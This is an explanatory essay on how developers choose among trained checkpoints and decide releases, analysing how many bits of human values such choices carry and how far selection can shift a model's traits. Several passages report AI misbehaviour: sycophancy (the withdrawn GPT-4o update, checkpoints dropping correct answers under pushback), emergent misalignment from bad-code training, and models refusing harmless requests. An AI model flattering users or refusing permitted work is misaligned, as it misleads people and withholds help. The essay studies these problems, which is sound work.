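# Checkpoint Selection and Release Decisions as a Channel for Human Values

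## Candidate models and the decisions people make about them

Checkpoint selection is the step in building a language model when a developer decides which of several trained versions to keep. The release decision comes later and determines whether that version goes to users. Developers make both choices routinely, mostly using test scores. These are also among the few times when people judge a model as a whole, including its opinions and manners. Both choices matter more as other models write more of the training data.

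A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces for a given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, describes how developers set them. First, in pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, usually through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

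At intervals during training, the software saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. A candidate is any checkpoint or finished training run that the developer could keep or release, and the pool is the set of N candidates from which the developer picks one.

### Where candidates come from

Saving many checkpoints from one training run is the way to get a pool of candidate models with the least compute. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and at the end of each run, which gave them 10, 11 or 31 candidates depending on the run's length. Across 75 runs, the median gap in test accuracy between a run's best and worst checkpoint was 3.5 percentage points. This gap makes the choice worth some thought, though the checkpoint that looks best may have scored higher partly by chance, because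 of which questions were on the test.

Separate runs give more variety. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of how reliably benchmarks guide development, assembled 465 models to represent the decisions developers face in pre-training. Ten differ only in the random seed that fixes the starting weights, and another ten only in the order of the data. Others come from 25 data recipes, and 120 are the last 30 checkpoints from each of four finished runs.

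Post-training also produces candidate models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers of this openly documented model family drew up nine candidate mixtures of prompts for one training stage and chose among them by their test results. Reinforcement learning can produce candidates too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's training uses several reward signals (whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it) and that their relative weighting shapes the model's behaviour. Training again with a different weighting therefore produces a new candidate.

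Developers can also make a candidate by averaging the weights of existing ones. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) explains that they did this because the scores of single checkpoints fluctuate from one step to the next during the main phase of pre-training. The developers averaged recent checkpoints over windows of three lengths, compared the results, and chose one of these averages as the base model for further training.

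Some of these differences affect values far more than others. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one base model on eleven mixtures of survey answers, from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic in steps of ten percentage points. Among each model's answers that matched either party's majority view, the share that matched the Democrats' ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 across the eleven models. The researchers designed the mixtures to reach both extremes, so a commercial pool of candidates would probably vary much less.

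Training on different ordinary datasets can also lead models to express different stances. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same small Llama model on two popular public datasets and used GPT-4o to classify the stance of its answers. On WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38. On Alpaca, a machine-generated set of everyday tasks, the probability of a neutral answer barely changed, while that of an answer supporting immigration rose by 0.15. The WildChat shift was essentially complete after about 9% of the training steps, so a developer choosing among later checkpoints from that run would probably have found little difference between them on this topic.

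The Alpaca result is a small example of drift: a change in a model's values across training or retraining that nobody chose. Alpaca exists to teach models to follow instructions, and more support for immigration came along with it. (Bhatia and colleagues use "value drift" more broadly, for any shift in expressed values over the course of training.)

### From the pool to the public

The developer of a generic assistant might fine-tune a base model on four data mixtures, with two random seeds for each, and save ten checkpoints per run, giving a pool of 80 candidates. The review that follows is roughly the one in OpenAI's account. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) called the evaluation steps in that account standard practice.

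Nobody can talk to 80 models at length, so software tests them first. It gives each candidate fixed sets of questions, then either grades the answers by rule, such as checking whether a number matches or a program passes its tests, or has another model grade them. The people involved see a table of numbers. Each number is a proxy score, a measured result that stands in for what people value, much as the share of thumbs-up clicks stands in for whether advice was good. OpenAI says it treats its own automatic evaluations as a proxy for usefulness to users.

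Producing these tables takes a lot of computation, and the scores vary between runs. The *Olmo 3* developers spent between 10 and 20% of their computing budget on evaluation while working out their recipe. When they ran the same models through the same tests three times, the scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and about 0.2 on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. A one-point lead on GPQA is therefore weak grounds for preferring a candidate, though the same lead on MMLU might reflect a real difference.

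The research team draws up a shortlist from the table, perhaps five of the 80, and somebody starts reading the models' responses. The *Olmo 3* developers varied the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), shortlisted the checkpoints with the best scores, and then put a series of "vibe-test" questions to each before making a final decision. Their final fine-tuned model was a weighted average of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates.

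The shortlisted candidates also have to pass safety tests. According to OpenAI, as of May 2025 these tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company used tests for hallucination and deception more to track general progress.

Hands-on testers see how a model behaves over a long stretch of use, which score tables don't show. At OpenAI, they are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. They can notice faults that nobody has written a test for. However, they give the people who decide an impression, and the company acknowledges that this involves "judgment and taste".

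The developer then tests the candidate with users. In an A/B test, a small share of users gets the candidate while the rest keep the current model. Unlike every earlier judge, these users bring their own problems. But each of them sees only a few replies, or two replies side by side, and never the candidate's behaviour across the whole population. The developer sees total thumbs up and down, preference rates and usage patterns, but not each user's reasons.

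By the time of the release decision for a product update, often only two models are left to choose from, the candidate and the one already in service. Lambert estimates that whoever decides has hundreds of separate signals to consider. He argues that researchers and engineers are trained by habit to trust a measured result over a gut feeling. If he is right, the behaviour that somebody thought to measure has more influence on the decision than the rest. A developer can also reverse a release for a time, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its April 2025 update of GPT-4o within days. A withdrawal is another choice between the same two models, made with far more evidence from use.

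Small projects go through a similar sequence with fewer people. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) documents a Tamil-first model whose developers set their selection rule before the pilot runs. A checkpoint had to stay close to an earlier one in translation, match or beat it at using software tools, and pass probes about its identity and about users in crisis. No checkpoint qualified, but those from steps 700 to 1,029 failed only one item, in which they accepted a user's false claim that they had earlier called themselves Gemma, another company's model. The developers judged this failure tolerable, waived the item, and took the earliest checkpoint that scored near the top on chat. When they read its answers, they found that some old faults were gone and some new ones had appeared. The first author then chose the version to release, which still fails the waived item.

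### Selection and training

Selection keeps one candidate and discards the rest without changing any candidate's weights, as training would. It can therefore only find behaviour that is already in the pool, while training can produce behaviour that no existing candidate shows. The same evidence can be used for both. OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward in reinforcement learning, where they altered the model, and as a metric in A/B tests, where they helped decide between finished models.

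In practice, making candidates and choosing among them overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications. When a failed test leads them to change the data mixture, the result influences the weights through their guess about what went wrong. This is a different channel from choosing among candidates, and it could carry much more information. Averaging checkpoints is also a borderline case, because it creates a new candidate with new weights, while choosing among the averages is selection.

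Scores can mislead in both activities. The Goodhart effect is the gap that opens between a proxy score and the true value when people choose candidates by that score. *Olmo 3* reports a training experiment that shows how such a gap can arise. The developers ran reinforcement learning only on the skill tested by IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether answers obey precise instructions. Higher IFEval scores went with lower scores on AlpacaEval, a measure of general chat quality. Anyone who picked a checkpoint from that run by its IFEval score would have tended to pick one that was worse at general chat. AlpacaEval is also a proxy, because it relies on a model as judge. Training on a mixture of tasks kept both scores high.

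### When models write the data

Post-training has traditionally taken a lot of human labour. People wrote example answers and compared pairs of answers, and training built those many small judgments into the model's weights. Synthetic data, generated by algorithms rather than people, is making this stage less labour-intensive, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

*Olmo 3* describes a training process that used other companies' models at three stages. Supervised fine-tuning for the smaller of its two reasoning models used about 2.27 million examples. Other companies' models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the answers, and GPT-4.1 wrote test cases used to filter some of the code. The next stage needed pairs of a better and a worse answer for 200,000 prompts. The developers took the better answer from a large Qwen model and the worse one from a small Qwen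 model, assuming the large model's answer would generally be better. In reinforcement learning, a Qwen model graded the open-ended chat answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

People were still involved. Real users had written many of the chat prompts, and the developers wrote the filtering rules, one of which removed reasoning that excessively reflected Chinese political values. The developers also decided on the mixtures and read the vibe-test answers. But their work was mostly selecting examples, then mixtures, then checkpoints, and they judged the finished model only when choosing checkpoints. It is harder to tell how much the largest companies rely on this approach. OpenAI mentions fine-tuning on answers "written by humans or existing models" but doesn't give the proportions.

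The final choice of checkpoint can also be automated. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to grasp implied meaning, picks its checkpoint by accuracy on questions that its own model pipeline generated. The model judge that supplied the training reward also grades these answers, using the same threshold. Because the public benchmarks aren't used in the selection, they provide a fairer test afterwards. People decide to adopt the rule, but no one's view of the candidates affects which one is chosen.

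When a person does choose, the choice conveys little information. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, such as the result of a fair coin toss. Picking one of eight equally likely candidates conveys three bits, a choice among N conveys at most log2 N, and a yes-or-no release decision conveys at most one. How much can we learn about what people value from such choices, compared with the thousands of written answers and ratings they partly replace?

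If some candidates have drifted and others have not, picking a good one may correct the drift. If all 80 have drifted the same way, a developer can refuse to release any of them but has nothing better to offer. Does selection correct drift, then, or does it only reject bad outcomes? Since nobody observes a candidate's true value directly, how wrong can a choice based on scores be, and does a larger pool increase or reduce the error?

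## How many bits a choice among candidates can carry

Suppose a developer keeps one of 32 candidates, and an outsider who has already studied all 32 hears which one. Anything new the outsider then learns about the developer's values must come from the choice, and information theory limits how much they can learn from it.

### Deriving the limit

Let C be the developer's choice and V the developer's values. The entropy of the choice, H(C) = −Σ p(i) log2 p(i), measures the outsider's uncertainty about it before hearing it, where p(i) is the probability that the developer picks candidate i. Entropy reaches its maximum, log2 N bits, when all N candidates are equally likely, with each p(i) equal to 1/N. Any other probabilities give a lower entropy, because the outsider can partly guess the choice.

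The mutual information I(V;C) is the average amount by which hearing C reduces uncertainty about V. It is symmetric, so we can calculate it from the side of the choice: I(V;C) = H(C) − H(C|V). The last term is the uncertainty about the choice that would remain for somebody who knew the developer's values completely. It can't be negative, so the mutual information can't exceed H(C). Taking the pool as known throughout,

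I(V;C) ≤ H(C) ≤ log2 N.

A choice between two candidates therefore conveys at most 1 bit. Each doubling of the pool adds one bit, so the limit is 3 bits for 8 candidates, 5 for 32, 6.3 for the pool of 80 in the earlier example, and 10 for 1,024. A developer who wanted to convey 20 bits in a single choice would need about a million candidates.

The limit doesn't depend on how much work goes into the decision. A team can spend weeks reading answers, but its choice of candidate 17 still conveys at most five bits. Bits also don't measure how much better the chosen model is, since a one-bit choice between a harmless model and a dangerous one can matter a great deal. The limit also excludes anything the developer expressed earlier by choosing the data and rewards that produced the pool.

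A developer who published a complete ranking of eight candidates could convey up to log2 8!, or about 15.3 bits, instead of the 3 bits possible by choosing one. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) relays a similar point from the researcher Susan Zhang about reinforcement learning. One pass-or-fail reward for a whole answer carries at most a bit, but rewards for intermediate steps can carry more.

### Predictable choices and noisy judges

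Most real choices convey less than log2 N bits. Suppose one of eight candidates leads on nearly every benchmark, so the outsider gives it a 90% chance of being chosen and considers the other seven equally likely. The entropy of the choice is then 0.75 bits, a quarter of the 3-bit limit.

When selection is fully automated, as in *PragReST*, the choice carries zero bits. Anyone who knows the selection rule and the scores can predict which checkpoint will be chosen, so the choice adds no information about anyone's values, no matter how many checkpoints are compared.

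Information can also be lost between values and choice. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models human feedback as a chain in which a person's values shape an internal judgment, which produces a visible signal. By the data-processing inequality, the signal can't contain more information about the values than either stage transmits. A release team's chain is longer because a score table and a shortlist usually come before the judgment. If the table gives a flattering candidate and a frank one the same scores, a team that sees only the table can't express a preference between them, however many candidates there are.

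Judges also make mistakes, which reduce how much their choices convey about their values. For example, a judge might choose between two equally likely options and pick the one that is better by the judge's own values 80% of the time. The choice has an entropy of 1 bit. For someone who knew the judge's values, the pick would still have an entropy of 0.72 bit, so the choice conveys only 0.28 bit about those values. A judge who is right 90% of the time conveys 0.53 bit, and one who is right 60% of the time conveys 0.03 bit.

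Judging errors also reduce the information conveyed by a choice from a larger pool. If a judge finds the best of eight candidates 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other seven at random, the choice conveys 0.9 bits out of a possible 3. That is slightly less than the 1 bit that an error-free choice between two candidates would convey.

### The rare veto

A release gate that approves 95% of what reaches it is another predictable choice. Its entropy is 0.95 × log2(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log2(1/0.05), or 0.29 bit. Each approval carries 0.07 bit, and each rejection carries 4.3 bits. A rejection can carry more than one bit because the one-bit limit on a yes-or-no decision applies to the average over many decisions, and rejections are rare.

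*sft v rl* relays the same idea from another researcher, Rishabh Agarwal, who argues that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change a model's weights more than confirming a one-in-ten one. The first confirmation carries 19.9 bits and the second carries 3.3.

The 4.3 bits indicate only that a candidate is among the 5% that the company turns down, not which feature led to the rejection. A written reason could identify the feature, but it is a separate message with its own limit. The figure also holds only if the verdict follows from the company's values. If two in five rejections came from tests that failed at random on acceptable models, the average information per decision would fall by about half, to 0.15 bit.

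### How far five bits go

Whether five bits is a lot depends on what they describe. Suppose a person's values consist of positions on d separate scales, such as how far candour should give way to kindness, or how readily an assistant should refuse a risky request. Suppose also that the positions are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with approximate descriptions, limits how accurately a message of R bits can describe them. If the bits are spread evenly across the scales, the fraction of the original variance that remains is at least 2^(−2R/d).

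| Candidates | Bits at most | Variance left, 1 dimension | 10 dimensions | 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 87% | 97% |
| 8 | 3 | 1.6% | 66% | 92% |
| 32 | 5 | 0.1% | 50% | 87% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.0001% | 25% | 76% |

A choice among 32 candidates can almost completely settle one question, but it can do little to settle fifty. Reducing the variance across 50 dimensions to 10% of its original value would take 83 bits, which a single choice could supply only if there were about 10^25 candidates.

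The eleven models that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned are a real example of the one-dimensional case. They lie along a line from Republican to Democratic, and picking one conveys up to 3.5 bits about where on that line the chooser wants the model to be. Candidates from ordinary training runs differ in many respects at once, and a developer who picks one has to accept all its traits together.

The percentages are also optimistic because they assume the best possible code. One yes-or-no answer about one normally distributed quantity leaves at least 36% of the variance, rather than 25%. Reaching 25% requires encoding many such quantities together, and nobody designs a pool of checkpoints as a code. But real values may overlap or differ in importance. A developer could then use the few available bits for what matters most and do better than the 50-dimension column suggests.

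Cao reaches a related limit without assuming scales. Suppose the chooser has one of M equally likely sets of values, and someone tries to identify which one from a signal that carries I bits. By Fano's inequality, the chance of error is at least 1 − (I + 1)/log2 M. With five bits and 1,024 possible sets, this is at least 40%. Counting gives a much stricter limit for a choice among 32 checkpoints. The choice can point to at most 32 of the 1,024 sets, so the guess is wrong at least 97% of the time.

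### Labels, rewards and written principles

The judgments people supply during training are limited too. A label recording which of two answers a person preferred carries at most one bit. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) puts human feedback at about one to two bits per comparison, but anything above one bit requires a richer answer than A or B, such as a four-point scale for strength of preference. If labellers are right 80% of the time, 10,000 labels carry at most about 2,800 bits, and less if many of them repeat the same information. That is still more than 500 times the five-bit limit for a choice among 32 candidates.

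Labels count as separate human decisions only if people make them. A fixed rule labelled the 200,000 pairs of answers in *Olmo 3*. Anyone who knows the rule can predict every label, so the pairs contain only one human decision about labelling, which is the choice of rule.

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a program judges each attempt, which yields at most one bit. *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts 320,000 bits for a run with about 10,000 maths problems and 32 attempts at each, and 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million attempts.

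Both totals assume a full bit per attempt. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives a tighter figure of k × H(R) bits for k attempts at a problem, where R is the pass-or-fail reward. The calculation is the same as for the release gate, so a model that already succeeds 95% of the time gets 0.29 bit from each attempt. These bits concern correct answers to maths problems, which reveal little about anyone's values.

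Text can carry much more information than a choice among candidates. The essay *bits per sample* contrasts pretraining, where every token (a word or part of one) provides a signal, with a single reward at the end of an attempt that may be tens of thousands of tokens long. Written principles are dense in the same way as pretraining text. A page of 3,000 characters takes up 24,000 bits as plain text, but English is so predictable that the page contains only about 3,000 bits of information by Claude Shannon's classic estimate of about one bit per letter. In theory, that equals 600 choices among 32 candidates, at five bits each.

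But these are upper limits on different channels, and far less information about values may get through. Much of a page of principles is phrasing, and the trained model may not follow the principles themselves. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize* (2026) reports that training can store little even when the limit is high. The paper studies adapters, small sets of added weights that developers train while leaving the main model unchanged. It measures how many fewer bits an adapter needs to encode the answers it was trained on than comparable unseen answers.

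For adapters trained on example answers to addition problems, the advantage was 215 bits, against 22 for control adapters trained on other additions. For adapters trained by reinforcement learning, it was 113 bits against 55. So supervised training, whose limit counts every token of every answer, left roughly 190 bits specific to the examples, and reinforcement learning left about 60. (What the adapters learned about addition in general doesn't count towards either figure.)

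For values, the nearest thing to such a measurement is in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took people's ratings of items such as toxic chat replies and political opinions, had a language model write a short description of each person's values from some of the ratings, and tested how well a second model could use it to predict the rest. On the four larger datasets, the descriptions kept more than 70% of the usable information in the ratings they came from, so a short text can hold most of what helps to predict a person's answers. This doesn't show whether a model trained on that text would behave accordingly.

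### How many bits do values need?

The argument that values need many bits assumes that they are numerous and unrelated. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) models alignment as an exchange of messages between people and AI systems, which continues until their estimates of M objectives differ by no more than ε, with high probability. In the worst case, one person and one AI system must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to M log(1/ε), even if both are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. In the rate-distortion formula, too, the number of bits rises in proportion to the number of values but only slowly with the precision required. By that formula, a thousand independent values would need about 1,660 bits to bring the variance down to 10% of its original level.

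The mathematics is sound, but it describes a worst case in which reaching agreement on one objective doesn't help in reaching agreement on the next. People's values may not fit that case. Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into a few groups and gave each group a single description of its values. Two groups kept 60% and 51% of the usable information about individual raters on datasets about toxicity and political opinion, respectively. Eight groups did roughly as well as giving each rater a personal description.

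Assigning a person to one of eight groups takes three bits, the same as choosing among eight candidates. So on these two subjects, a small pool could in principle capture much of how people differ, if its candidates matched the groups.

On the other two large datasets, which cover hate speech and moral judgments, grouping kept at least 20% of the information but predicted ratings much less well. Sorensen and colleagues can't tell whether their method missed the right groups or the judgments are harder to group. Their method also captures only differences between people, so it leaves out values that nearly everyone shares, which a model could still lack.

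The post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that values must be simple to be learnable. It applies a published formula for learning goals from demonstrations and finds that learning values with 1,000 dimensions would take at least 20 billion demonstrations, about 200 times as many as learning values with ten.

The argument overreaches because the formula shows how many demonstrations are enough, not that fewer would fail. But the post does propose a useful test. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions of a person's choices should stop improving much after about 150 pairwise comparisons. At one bit each, those comparisons could carry as much information as 30 choices among 32 candidates.

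The opposing view is that values may be complicated, but a pretrained model has already learned them from human writing. The chooser then only needs a pointer, a short message that picks out the right values from those the model can represent. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested the equivalent claim for skills in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. They looked for short programs that could use a pretrained model's weights, counting the length of any prompt, data or adapter the program contained.

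The programs they found were very short. Before adaptation, their pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. A program of 4,358 bits raised the score of the largest model, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, to 72.2%. With a smaller Olmo 3 model that had random weights, no program they tried scored above 1.1%, so the short program depended on what the model had learned in pretraining. The best scores on following precise instructions required much longer programs, of just over 10^7 bits. These program lengths are upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist.

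Even the short programs would take many selections to convey. At 32 candidates per choice, 4,358 bits would take 872 choices, and 10^7 bits would take about two million. These skills also have clear right answers, and nobody has made the same measurement for a set of values.

Morris and colleagues used even fewer bits, getting a Qwen model to 91% on GSM8K by adjusting only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. They give its starting score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another, so the gain could be about 15 points or about 3, and they note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Those 26 bytes are 208 bits, which would take only 42 choices among 32 candidates, at five bits per choice.

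Finding those 208 bits took far more than 208 bits of feedback. Training went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem per pass, which gives 90,000 rewards and up to 90,000 bits. A person who knew the right 13 numbers could have sent them in 26 bytes, but nobody knew them. Values pose the same difficulty, because people can often recognise a well-behaved model but can't write down the weights that would produce it. A developer who relies on selection can only wait for such a model to appear among the candidates.

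*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, offers a reason why a few bits sometimes have a large effect. A pass-or-fail reward concerns only what the developer wants, whereas most of what a model learns by predicting text is irrelevant to any one task. A few relevant bits are enough when the pretrained model is already close to the desired behavior, but not when it still has a lot to learn. The argument leaves out the possibility that the reward is wrong. This is a large omission for checkpoint selection, because a choice based on a misleading score uses up the same few bits.

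Critics of the pointer argument reply that a pointer is an index into a very large space of possible values. They say it can be short only because pretraining has already distinguished those values, so the total information required hasn't changed. Both sides can be right. The total is H(V) = I(V;W) + H(V|W), where V stands for the values and W for the pretrained weights. Pretraining doesn't reduce H(V), but the chooser has to supply only H(V|W), the uncertainty about the values that remains once the weights are known.

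The part that pretraining supplies is easy to obtain because so much text already exists. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 trained on about 10^13 tokens and can store about 3 × 10^13 bits, or three per token. Even a million bits about values is small by comparison.

Pretraining text contains the values of many people who disagree, and more text doesn't settle which of those values the model should act on. Ten bits are enough to pick out the wanted set of values if pretraining gives it a probability of one in a thousand, but the chooser needs a thousand bits if it is one of 2^1000 equally likely sets.

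Some evidence suggests the pointer could be very short. A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites experiments in which training a model to write bad code also made it give false medical advice and praise Hitler. One or a few directions in the model's internal activity often controlled the change, as though the model had a single dial for goodness.

Another commenter objects that this doesn't make goodness simple. A model probably has a direction for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The objection is correct about the total number of bits needed to describe goodness, but it applies less to selection, where the message goes to a model that already has the concept. However, the model's concept may differ from the chooser's. If its concept of a good answer includes agreeing with whoever is talking, a model further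 along that direction will also flatter more. Separating goodness from flattery then takes more bits and a pool in which some candidates have one without the other.

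## How far selection can shift a model's values

Choosing one of 32 candidates conveys at most five bits of information, whether the candidates are almost identical or very different. How far the choice shifts the released model's values also depends on how much the candidates differ and how well the judge can tell them apart.

### The expected gain

Suppose every candidate has a true value on some trait, such as honesty, and these values are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the spread. The judge sees only a proxy score. The judge's accuracy, r, is the correlation between that score and the true value. If the judge keeps the candidate with the highest score, its true value will on average exceed an average candidate's by

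gain = r × σ × m(N),

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The winner's score lies, on average, m(N) standard deviations above the mean score. But part of any high score is error, so a candidate whose score is z standard deviations above the mean has a true value that is, on average, only r × z standard deviations above the mean true value. Multiplying by σ converts the result into the trait's units.

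| Candidates | Bits at most | Gain with a perfect judge, m(N) | Gain when r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.56σ | 0.28σ |
| 8 | 3 | 1.42σ | 0.71σ |
| 32 | 5 | 2.07σ | 1.03σ |
| 1,024 | 10 | 3.25σ | 1.62σ |

The gain grows slowly because extreme values are rare in a normal distribution. The chance that a draw exceeds a high value t falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). The best of N draws should lie near the value that about one draw in N exceeds, which is roughly √(2 ln N). This approximation is too high for small pools (2.04 instead of 1.42 for eight candidates), but the gain does grow roughly with the square root of the number of bits. Going from 8 candidates to 1,024 requires 128 times as many models for 2.3 times the gain.

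With eight candidates and r = 0.5, the developer gains 0.71σ, equivalent to moving from the average candidate to the 76th percentile. With a perfect judge, the developer would gain more from just three candidates. To match a perfect judge choosing among eight, a developer with r = 0.5 would need about 270 candidates.

The formula also assumes independent candidates, but checkpoints from one run are far from independent. The earlier pool of 80 came from only eight runs. m(N) would be 2.43 if all 80 were independent, and 1.42 if the checkpoints within each run were identical, since the pool would then effectively contain only eight candidates. The true value probably lies between the two.

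### Dividing the gain among many traits

Suppose the judge cares equally about 16 independent traits, each with standard deviation σ, and ranks eight candidates by the sum. The variances add, so the sum has a standard deviation of 4σ. A perfect judge's pick gains 1.42 × 4σ, or 5.7σ, on the sum, but only 0.36σ on each trait. With d traits, the gain on each is m(N)σ/√d.

A shift of 0.36σ is small compared with the differences between candidates, so the winner will typically still be below average on nearly six of the 16 traits. If r is 0.5, the gain per trait falls to 0.18σ. Even a perfect judge choosing among 1,024 candidates would raise each trait by only 0.81σ.

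A judge who cares about only one trait can gain the full 1.42σ on it and leave the other 15 to chance. If good traits tend to occur together, selecting for all 16 produces a larger gain on each. A correlation of 0.3 between every pair of traits raises that gain from 0.36σ to 0.83σ. If something like a single underlying factor determined how good a model was on every trait, the gain on each would approach 1.42σ.

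### How unusual the winner is

Researchers often describe selection by its divergence instead. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different the distribution of winners is from that of ordinary candidates. For the best of N it is

ln N − (N−1)/N nats,

where a nat is 1.44 bits. For eight candidates this comes to 1.20 nats, or 1.74 bits.

The formula follows from the winner's percentile, u, among all the candidates that the training process could produce. An ordinary candidate's percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The best of N falls below u only if all N candidates do, which has probability u^N, so the winner's density is N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the winner's average of the logarithm of that density, ln N + (N−1) ln u. Since ln u averages −1/N for the winner, the divergence is ln N − (N−1)/N.

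This figure is lower than log2 8, or 3 bits, because the two measure different things. Three bits is the most that someone who already knows the pool can learn from the choice. The divergence measures how selection changes the kind of model that comes out, for someone who has never seen the pool. It would be exactly ln 8 nats, or 3 bits, if the procedure always delivered a model from the top eighth of possible candidates. Taking the best of eight doesn't guarantee that, because about a third of such pools contain no candidate from the top eighth.

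Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one good and one bad. Selection can at most make the good outcome certain, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with N. They also show that the formula is nearly exact when the same outcome is unlikely to appear twice in the pool.

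Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that the formula is exact when scores vary continuously and no two outcomes share a score. Two training runs almost never produce the same weights, but a judge who only sorts candidates into good and bad uses just two scores, so different candidates share a score and the formula overstates how much selection changes.

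Both papers analyse a model that writes several replies to a prompt and keeps the best, so selection happens again for every prompt. Developers choose a checkpoint only once, so those 1.20 nats are the total for everything the model does.

The KL divergence also limits the expected gain in score. Mroueh shows that this gain is at most √(2 × KL) × σ if the scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. For the best of eight, the limit is 1.55σ, close to the 1.42σ that a perfect judge gets. The same limit applies to any method with the same divergence from the original distribution, so a cleverer selection rule wouldn't help much. A pool with heavier tails, where exceptional candidates are more common, could allow a larger gain.

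### Traits that are missing or come together

If every candidate has the same value on a trait, σ is zero and so is the gain, however large the pool. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports results close to this case. The study tested 13 checkpoints of open models by asking multiple-choice questions and then objecting to the answers. The base models largely kept their answers, but all nine post-trained checkpoints dropped correct answers more often than their base models did, regardless of how confident they had been. Choosing among those nine could have reduced this tendency but not eliminated it.

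Selection also can't separate traits that always occur together. Suppose helpfulness and flattery correlate at 0.6 across the pool. A perfect judge who picks the most helpful of eight candidates raises helpfulness by 1.42σ but also raises flattery by 0.85σ. Ranking candidates by how helpful they are for their level of flattery would keep flattery at its average level but reduce the gain in helpfulness to 1.14σ. With a correlation of 0.95, that gain would be only 0.44σ, and with a perfect correlation it would be zero.

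*Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of when models refuse requests, found that in some runs, further training made models refuse fewer harmless requests but comply with more harmful ones. A developer choosing a checkpoint from such a run can reduce one fault only by accepting more of the other. A different training recipe that avoided this trade-off would help more than extra checkpoints from the original recipe.

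Yao and colleagues also show how one measurement can combine two traits. A model changes its answer only when the user's claim influences it enough to overcome its initial confidence. A candidate that changes its answer less often may therefore just be more confident, without giving the user's opinion any less weight.

### Would ten bits make people much more altruistic?

In a discussion of the post *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), a commenter relays a more optimistic argument about selection from the researcher Quintin Pope. If 1,024 random people were ranked by how much they care about others, the gap between the top person and the median would be large, and picking out that top person takes only ten bits of selection. Ten bits of selection on the genes and experiences that make people altruistic could therefore make them far more altruistic. Another part of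 the argument is that people would differ much less in altruism if it were as hard to improve as the ability to fly, in which they hardly differ at all.

By the formula, the top person in a perfect ranking would be 3.25σ above average, but whether that is a massive improvement depends on the size of σ and the shape of the distribution. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 cm, so the tallest of 1,024 men would typically be about 23 cm above average, which is striking but within the familiar human range. If altruism is distributed like height, the gain is limited in the same way. But if it is distributed more like charitable giving, where a few people give hundreds of times as much as the median person, the formula could greatly understate the gain because it assumes a normal distribution.

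The ranking would also have to be accurate. Nobody can observe altruism directly, and a ranking based on reputation or a questionnaire might correlate with actual altruism at r = 0.5, which would halve the gain to 1.62σ. The person ranked first might also be unusually good at appearing altruistic.

Another comment in the discussion points out that selection needs more than variation. Agents drawn at random from all possible agents would differ enormously, but almost none would care about people, so the best of 1,024 would probably be no use. The argument works for humans because most people already care about others to some degree, and selection among models needs candidates that do too.

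The comparison with flying is weaker, because a lack of variation shows only that selection can't improve something, and other methods still might. Selecting among people can't produce one who flies, but people have built aircraft. Similarly, retraining can change a model's values when the available checkpoints don't differ enough for selection to do so.

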